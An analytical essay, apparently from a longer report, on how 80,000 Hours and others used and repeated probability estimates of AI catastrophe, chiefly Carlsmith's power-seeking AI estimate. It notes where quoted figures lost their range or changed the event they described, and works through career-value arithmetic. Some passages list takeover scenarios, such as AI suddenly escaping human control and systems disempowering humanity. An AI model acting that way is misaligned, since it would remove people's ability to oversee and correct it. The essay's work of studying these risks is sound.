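80,000 Hours now thinks that powerful AI is closer than it seemed, which probably raises the risk, and that newcomers have many concrete research projects to join. Those changes could offset a tenfold rise in staff, but 80,000 Hours hasn't published a calculation showing that they do. The old rubric may also have put too much weight on neglectedness, as *Against neglectedness* argues. If so, the field's growth matters less than the lost points suggest, but AI's early lead was also smaller than its score implied, because much of that score came from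 so few people working on it.

### Whether the figure put AI first

Comparisons between catastrophes are the best evidence that the probability affected the ranking. In 2022 Hilton gave the 10% estimate and concluded, in the same passage, that AI was a bigger threat to humanity's long-term future than any other issue 80,000 Hours knew of. In the current profile, 80,000 Hours similarly writes that, after reviewing a range of possible existential threats, it has "consistently found" that a catastrophe caused by AI seems the most likely. The career guide also ranks climate change below AI and pandemics, partly because climate change is unlikely to end civilisation. If 80,000 Hours had thought the chance of an AI catastrophe was one in a million, none of this reasoning would have put AI first.

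But this reasoning requires only a rough comparison between risks, and the exact number also seems to have mattered little in practice. 80,000 Hours has ranked AI first since 2016, five years before Carlsmith released his draft. AI stayed first when the published estimate changed from a range to 10%, and when 80,000 Hours stopped giving an estimate of its own. Carlsmith's report therefore can't explain why AI reached the top, though it may have helped persuade readers that AI belonged there.

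80,000 Hours has even ranked a problem highly without estimating its probability. Its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* explains why it placed AI-enabled power grabs, in which a small group uses AI to take control, near the top. 80,000 Hours isn't sure how likely or severe these power grabs could be, but says they might still deserve more new people than AI takeover does, because so few work on them. The career guide puts the number of people working on them in the tens.

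Individual career changes don't always depend on a number either. The guide describes Neel Nanda, a mathematics student who doubted the argument about future generations. 80,000 Hours introduced him to researchers, he found several internships, and he now leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies how AI models work internally. He credits the advice with making safety research seem "a more concrete and realistic career path". He also came to believe AI was a danger to people alive today, so the size of the risk also mattered to him.

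Checking whether the top problem stays first is a crude test, however, because its lead can shrink without disappearing. The guide now describes loss of control of AI, AI-enabled concentration of power and engineered pandemics as "nearly tied". A twofold error in the AI estimate would not have eliminated a thousandfold lead over global health in 2016, but it could easily change the order of these three problems. The author, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, thinks the 5% median from the survey of AI researchers is too low, and readers would benefit from knowing by how much.

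### What 80,000 Hours said when it shifted to AGI

The 2025 decision to concentrate on AGI is a better test than the ranking, because 80,000 Hours had to explain a change in how it used its own staff. 80,000 Hours announced the decision on 20 March in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (Bowerman, 2025) and gave three main reasons.

- AGI by 2030 had become plausible, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier.
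- People had a chance to influence the technology before laws and norms were settled.
- 80,000 Hours was in a position to help more people use that chance.

The announcement refers to "the significant risks involved" and the limited work on reducing them, but it gives no probability of catastrophe. All three reasons would read the same whether the risk were 5% or 20%. The first two concern timing. Timing also explains the organisation's change of course in 2025 better than a risk estimate does, because AI had already been the top problem for nine years.

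The size of the risk still mattered. 80,000 Hours called the shift a bet and acknowledged that people might disagree with it because they had different views of how dangerous advanced AI is. When it updated its list of problems, it conceded that factory farming or global health might be more promising if the risks from AI turned out to be lower than it thought, but it did not say how much lower. It also planned to look for signs that the strategy was failing, such as new information about where AI was heading or about its own ability to help.

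80,000 Hours said its shift would leave areas unrelated to AI more neglected as it stopped investigating them, and it encouraged others to set up careers advice on subjects such as nuclear security. By its own method, this greater neglect makes each new person in those areas somewhat more valuable.

### Whether small probabilities should guide a career

Many people object to basing a career on what Qureshi calls "a speculative story about something that may or may not ever happen". Writing for 80,000 Hours, she replies that nobody who tries to do good can avoid uncertainty, and that someone who takes no risks may miss the best opportunities. She recommends comparing the expected value of different options and tempering the answer with common sense. She sympathises with people who fear they might achieve nothing when they could have done a lot of good elsewhere, but she thinks the world will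 be better off if some people take that chance.

Qureshi also argues that the stakes are very high and the probabilities "aren't that low". Her claim about the probabilities depends on the risk estimates, so stating those estimates with too much certainty would make her reply look stronger than it is.

Even a high risk of catastrophe doesn't fully answer the objection that working on AI safety is a Pascal's mugging. In that thought experiment, a stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises an enormous benefit that will almost certainly never come. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, argues that the relevant probability is the chance that a person's own work prevents the disaster. For example, a 50% chance of an asteroid hitting the Earth would be no reason to throw stones at it. Thornley still thinks an individual's chance of helping with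 AI is high enough to be worth taking.

The earlier figures give a rough estimate of one person's chance of averting the catastrophe. If the risk is 10%, 300 people work on it, and doubling their number would remove 1% of that risk, each newcomer's chance is about 1 in 300,000. With 3,000 people in the field it is 1 in 3 million, and if the risk is also only 1%, it is 1 in 30 million. Even this lowest chance, multiplied by 8 billion lives, gives an expected total of about 267 lives saved. Expected value therefore makes this look like an excellent career, although the person would almost certainly make no difference to whether the catastrophe happened.

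People accept similar odds elsewhere. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* gives the example of voting. The chance of casting the deciding vote in an election with more than 10 million voters can be below one in a million, but many people think voting is worthwhile because the result affects everyone. A commenter on Thornley's post wrote that tiny contributions can add up to a large one. In the example above, 3,000 new workers, each with a 1 in 3 million chance, would together lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points.

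These replies work better for small probabilities than for unstable ones. Past elections help people estimate the odds of a deciding vote, and voting takes an hour rather than a working life. Carlsmith's central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood. If doubling the spending on AI safety removed 0.1% of the risk, AI would rank above global health once the estimated risk passed 4.2%. That threshold is within Carlsmith's range, so anyone who followed the arithmetic strictly could switch between AI and malaria as his estimate moved.

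The advice from 80,000 Hours on personal fit makes its recommendations depend less on the risk estimate. The career guide says it is better to take an amazing opportunity on a second-tier problem than a mediocre one on a top problem. The old scoring system gave up to four points for fit, equivalent to a hundredfold difference in impact. For someone with a strong talent for global health and little for AI, that would outweigh the tenfold gap between a 1% and a 10% risk.

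## How smaller advisors and other writers repeated the figures

Risk estimates keep changing as people repeat them. Smaller organisations take them from the main advisors, and journalists, students and philosophers quote both groups. Some of these writers leave out a range or describe a different event, some give the source more authority than it had, and some count one estimate as two. The cases here aren't a representative sample, so they can't show how common each change is.

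### Advisors that drew on the larger ones

Effective Altruism New Zealand's *AI Safety* is a short introduction for people thinking of donating or changing career, and it directs them to 80,000 Hours for references. It doesn't repeat the 10% figure or give any other probability of catastrophe. It defines existential risks as ones that could cause "human extinction, or an equally permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity".

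The page also gives no range for its figure of around 400 people working directly on existential risks from AI. The figure matches a count that 80,000 Hours once used, but Hilton gave a wide interval with his original count. The figure is now out of date.

Effective Altruism New Zealand reports that AI safety work saves a life, in expectation, for between $1.06 and $1,200. It compares this with about $4,500 for the best global health charities and concludes that donating to AI safety could be 4 to 4,480 times as effective. The upper figure is slightly wrong, since $4,500 divided by $1.06 is about 4,245. A bigger problem is that any such cost depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much the money would reduce that chance, and the group's page gives neither estimate.

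At $1.06 a life, $1 billion would save about 943 million lives. If only the 8 billion people alive today counted, the money would have to lower the chance of everyone dying by nearly 12 percentage points, which is more than the whole risk that 80,000 Hours estimated in 2022. The same calculation at $1,200 a life gives a reduction of only 0.01 points. Whoever produced the $1.06 figure may have counted future generations, started from a much higher risk, or assumed that the first few dollars do far more good than later ones, and a donor can't tell whether to believe the figure without knowing which.

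The German advisor Effektiv Spenden used a survey instead. The English adaptation by Giving What We Can reported that nearly half of the researchers put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, but the survey's category was "extremely bad" outcomes, which was not limited to extinction. Either organisation could have made the change.

The adaptation then urges readers to take the risk extremely seriously, in a sentence that begins "If this is true". It is unclear what "this" refers to. The survey is good evidence that many researchers held the belief, but much weaker evidence that the belief is correct. The adaptation also leaves out the 25% of respondents who put the chance at zero. Another 48% put it at 10% or more, so only about 27% gave an answer in between, although the median of 5% falls there.

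A wiki article on the Effective Altruism Forum, in a version edited by David M (2023), handled the same survey better. In about the same space, it quotes the phrase "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" and gives both the 5% median and the 48%. But it then claims that these probabilities are at least 100,000 times too high to count as Pascalian (too small to act on), which would put the cut-off at about 1 in 2 million or lower. As Thornley argues, someone choosing a career should instead consider the chance that their own work prevents the disaster, which could easily be below that cut-off.

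### How advisors became "AI experts"

The public explainer accurately quoted 80,000 Hours' sentence containing "something like 10%", but its introduction to the quotation wrongly credited the estimate to "80,000 Hours' team of AI experts".

80,000 Hours is a careers organisation, and Wiblin had conceded in 2017 that it wasn't the best qualified to judge. The description "AI experts" wouldn't have suited the next edition either. Hilton, who wrote it, was a research analyst who had worked for the British government and done research in economics and physics. 10% could still be a reasonable guess, since an outsider who reads widely may judge a field's disagreements better than people inside it. But someone who hears "AI experts" will probably imagine people who build or study the systems, and so give the number more weight.

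The explainer was an entry in a contest for material that could introduce AI risk to non-technical readers. One commenter advised against citing 80,000 Hours, partly because the article was old, and thought it "better for ethos [credibility] to cite something that looks like a paper". The commenter suggested Carlsmith's report or a survey of AI researchers.

There is a good reason to prefer Carlsmith's report, which is that readers can check his reasoning step by step. Looking like a paper is a worse reason, because his total is one person's judgement however many footnotes surround it. Replacing the citation would also have required changes to the text. The explainer gives its 10% as the combined risk from four scenarios:

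- an AI suddenly escapes human control;
- people gradually hand over control to systems they no longer understand;
- terrorists or hostile states use AI as a weapon;
- AI makes war between existing powers more likely.

Carlsmith's estimate excludes the last two unless an AI is also seeking power for itself, and it only covers the period up to 2070. The survey covers a broader event, but its median was 5%, half the number in the explainer. A writer who changed the source to gain credibility but kept the rest of the sentence would have corrected one error and introduced another.

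### Which catastrophe the number describes

Academic writers can alter a figure too. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a *Philosophy Compass* review, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini report that Carlsmith "estimates that an AI catastrophe is >10% likely by 2070". They name him, keep the date and don't round "above 10%" down to 10%, but they leave out his warning that his numbers are unstable and that readers should hold them lightly.

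The review also applies the figure to a different event. Carlsmith estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe, but the review defines catastrophic risk as "globally devastating harm or threats to human existence, autonomy or potential", which could include a disaster from which humanity recovers. The wider definition doesn't make the sentence false, because the figure is given as a minimum and counting more outcomes can't lower the probability. If the review had used his original 5%, it would have understated the risk he saw, since he thought recoverable disasters were more likely than permanent ones.

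Bales and colleagues soften the estimate in another way, using Carlsmith as their example of theorists who consider catastrophe unlikely but think that "even small chances of disaster" deserve attention. A catastrophe with a probability just above 10% is unlikely, but Carlsmith called even his earlier 5% estimate "disturbingly substantive". A reader who remembers only that he considered the chance small would misunderstand why he wrote the report.

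News coverage has tended to reduce the risk to extinction alone. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines about the 2023 AI Impacts survey as variations on the claim that researchers see a 5% chance that AI "could wipe out humanity". The survey's main question also counted permanent and severe disempowerment, which people could survive. Attributing the figure to researchers in general also makes a median sound like a consensus. The magazine criticises the survey as possibly biased towards alarm, but it introduces the headline version as the paper's "sobering finding", so even sceptical readers get the narrower claim.

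The public paid far more attention to such figures in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports Evan Hubinger's figure of over 10% with both the event (human extinction) and the period. But it presents other people's numbers as similar positions, including the 25% chance that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave of things going "really, really badly". That phrase could include extinction, but also a dictatorship or a war that most people survive. A reader who compared the two numbers might wrongly conclude that Amodei was more than twice as worried about extinction as Hubinger.

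Axios also explains why leaving out the range matters more for outsiders. Inside an AI company, 10% can be "shorthand for enormous uncertainty", because colleagues know how little evidence there is. Most people hear it as they would hear a safety engineer give a 10% chance of a crash. The engineer would base the number on test results and accident records, and a newspaper reader has no reason to suspect that an AI researcher lacks similar evidence. Stating the range would show that the number isn't exact, though it wouldn't make the risk acceptable.

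### Premise values without a source

Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, has an article on Carlsmith's argument that gives a credence for every premise in his later, higher estimate. The article has no footnotes, and Carlsmith doesn't appear to have published these credences. He gave only a new total in May 2022, and when he compared himself with the superforecasters premise by premise in 2023, he still used his credences from 2021. The article links to the report and to that comparison, where readers can find the original six credences but not the later ones.

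Nobody can recover the missing values from the total, because many different sets of numbers produce it. The table shows two invented sets, with the changes from 2021 in bold.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Invented set A | Invented set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems possible | 65% | 65% | **90%** |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Alignment much harder | 40% | **60%** | **60%** |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 65% | 65% |
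| Humanity loses power | 40% | **60%** | 40% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Product | 5.1% | 11.6% | 10.7% |

Someone with the first set of probabilities has become more pessimistic about whether people can contain a disaster, while someone with the second mainly expects the technology to arrive within the period the estimate covers. They would disagree about what to fund. A table that fills in probabilities for the premises therefore attributes opinions to Carlsmith on the points where he wanted readers to be able to see where they disagreed.

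### One estimate counted twice

The same wiki lists 80,000 Hours as a separate estimate of about 10%. 80,000 Hours did publish that figure in 2022, but the guess drew on other people's estimates, and Hilton had based the profile's main argument on Carlsmith's. Counting the two estimates separately can change an average. For example, the average of 10% from Carlsmith, 10% from 80,000 Hours and 1% from the superforecasters who read Carlsmith's report is 7%. If the 80,000 Hours figure adds no information to Carlsmith's, only the other two numbers should count, and their average is 5.5%. The right average is probably somewhere in between, because Hilton consulted many people and could have departed from Carlsmith if he disagreed.

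A page that cites Carlsmith's 5% and the 3% from experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament as separate support may be double counting in a less obvious way, because the experts' figure may partly reflect his influence. The tournament's organisers gave participants background material that included seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, four of which were 5%. One participant later suspected that many people had treated Ord's 10% and Carlsmith's similar figure as the most pessimistic respectable view, and hadn't wanted to go above them. Another recalled that perhaps an eighth of their group had used Carlsmith's steps with their own numbers.

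The list can't have determined the results, however, because the superforecasters had the same material and ended with a median of 0.38%. They may have been better at ignoring the earlier figures, or may have noticed that most came from a small community whose members read each other's work.

### Repetitions that kept the meaning

American Security Today, a security news site, reprinted the old 80,000 Hours profile by Wiblin with its scoring table, which kept the estimate's range, the period it covered and the words "We estimate". The reprint won't change when 80,000 Hours updates its profile, so a reader could mistake a 2017 estimate for the current one.

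*Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary that began as a student's course project and that Stephen McAleese helped edit, shortens Carlsmith's argument without changing its meaning. It gives both of Carlsmith's totals and the 2070 date, and explains that each step assumes the earlier ones. It also clearly separates the student's own credences from Carlsmith's. The student's credences multiply to about 14%, which is unrelated to Carlsmith's similar figure for a trillion-dollar disaster.

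Even this summary, which repeats Carlsmith's warning that the specific numbers aren't the point, softens his "disturbingly substantive risk" to one that is "non-trivial and possibly significant". It also includes a simulation that people could easily misquote. The student drew six random numbers between 10% and 90%, multiplied them, and repeated this 100,000 times, getting an average of 1–2%. Multiplying six independent random numbers that each average 50% gives about 1.6% on average, whatever the steps are about, so the result is not an estimate of AI risk.

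The five-part check gives these results for three of the repetitions.

| Part | Public explainer, from 80,000 Hours | Bales and colleagues, from Carlsmith | *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, from Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Kept | Widened to "an AI catastrophe" | Kept |
| Period | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Conditions | None to keep | None to keep | None to keep |
| Whose belief | Hardened to "AI experts" | Kept | Kept |
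| Spread | None to keep | Dropped, with the warning about instability | Range dropped, but the warning about specific numbers kept |

Even a brief mention can repeat an estimate faithfully. In a comment on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, someone who collected such estimates noted that the survey's answers seemed higher than Carlsmith's, and added in brackets that Carlsmith's estimate covered only the period before 2070 and one type of scenario.

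Thorstad openly changes Carlsmith's argument, saying in a footnote that he restates the six premises as separate claims, without assuming that the earlier ones are true. The change would matter a great deal if he had kept Carlsmith's probabilities, because the 40% chance of humanity losing power assumes that the earlier premises are true, and it falls to 5.4% without that assumption. Thorstad gives no probabilities for the restated premises, so readers cannot take a wrong figure from him.
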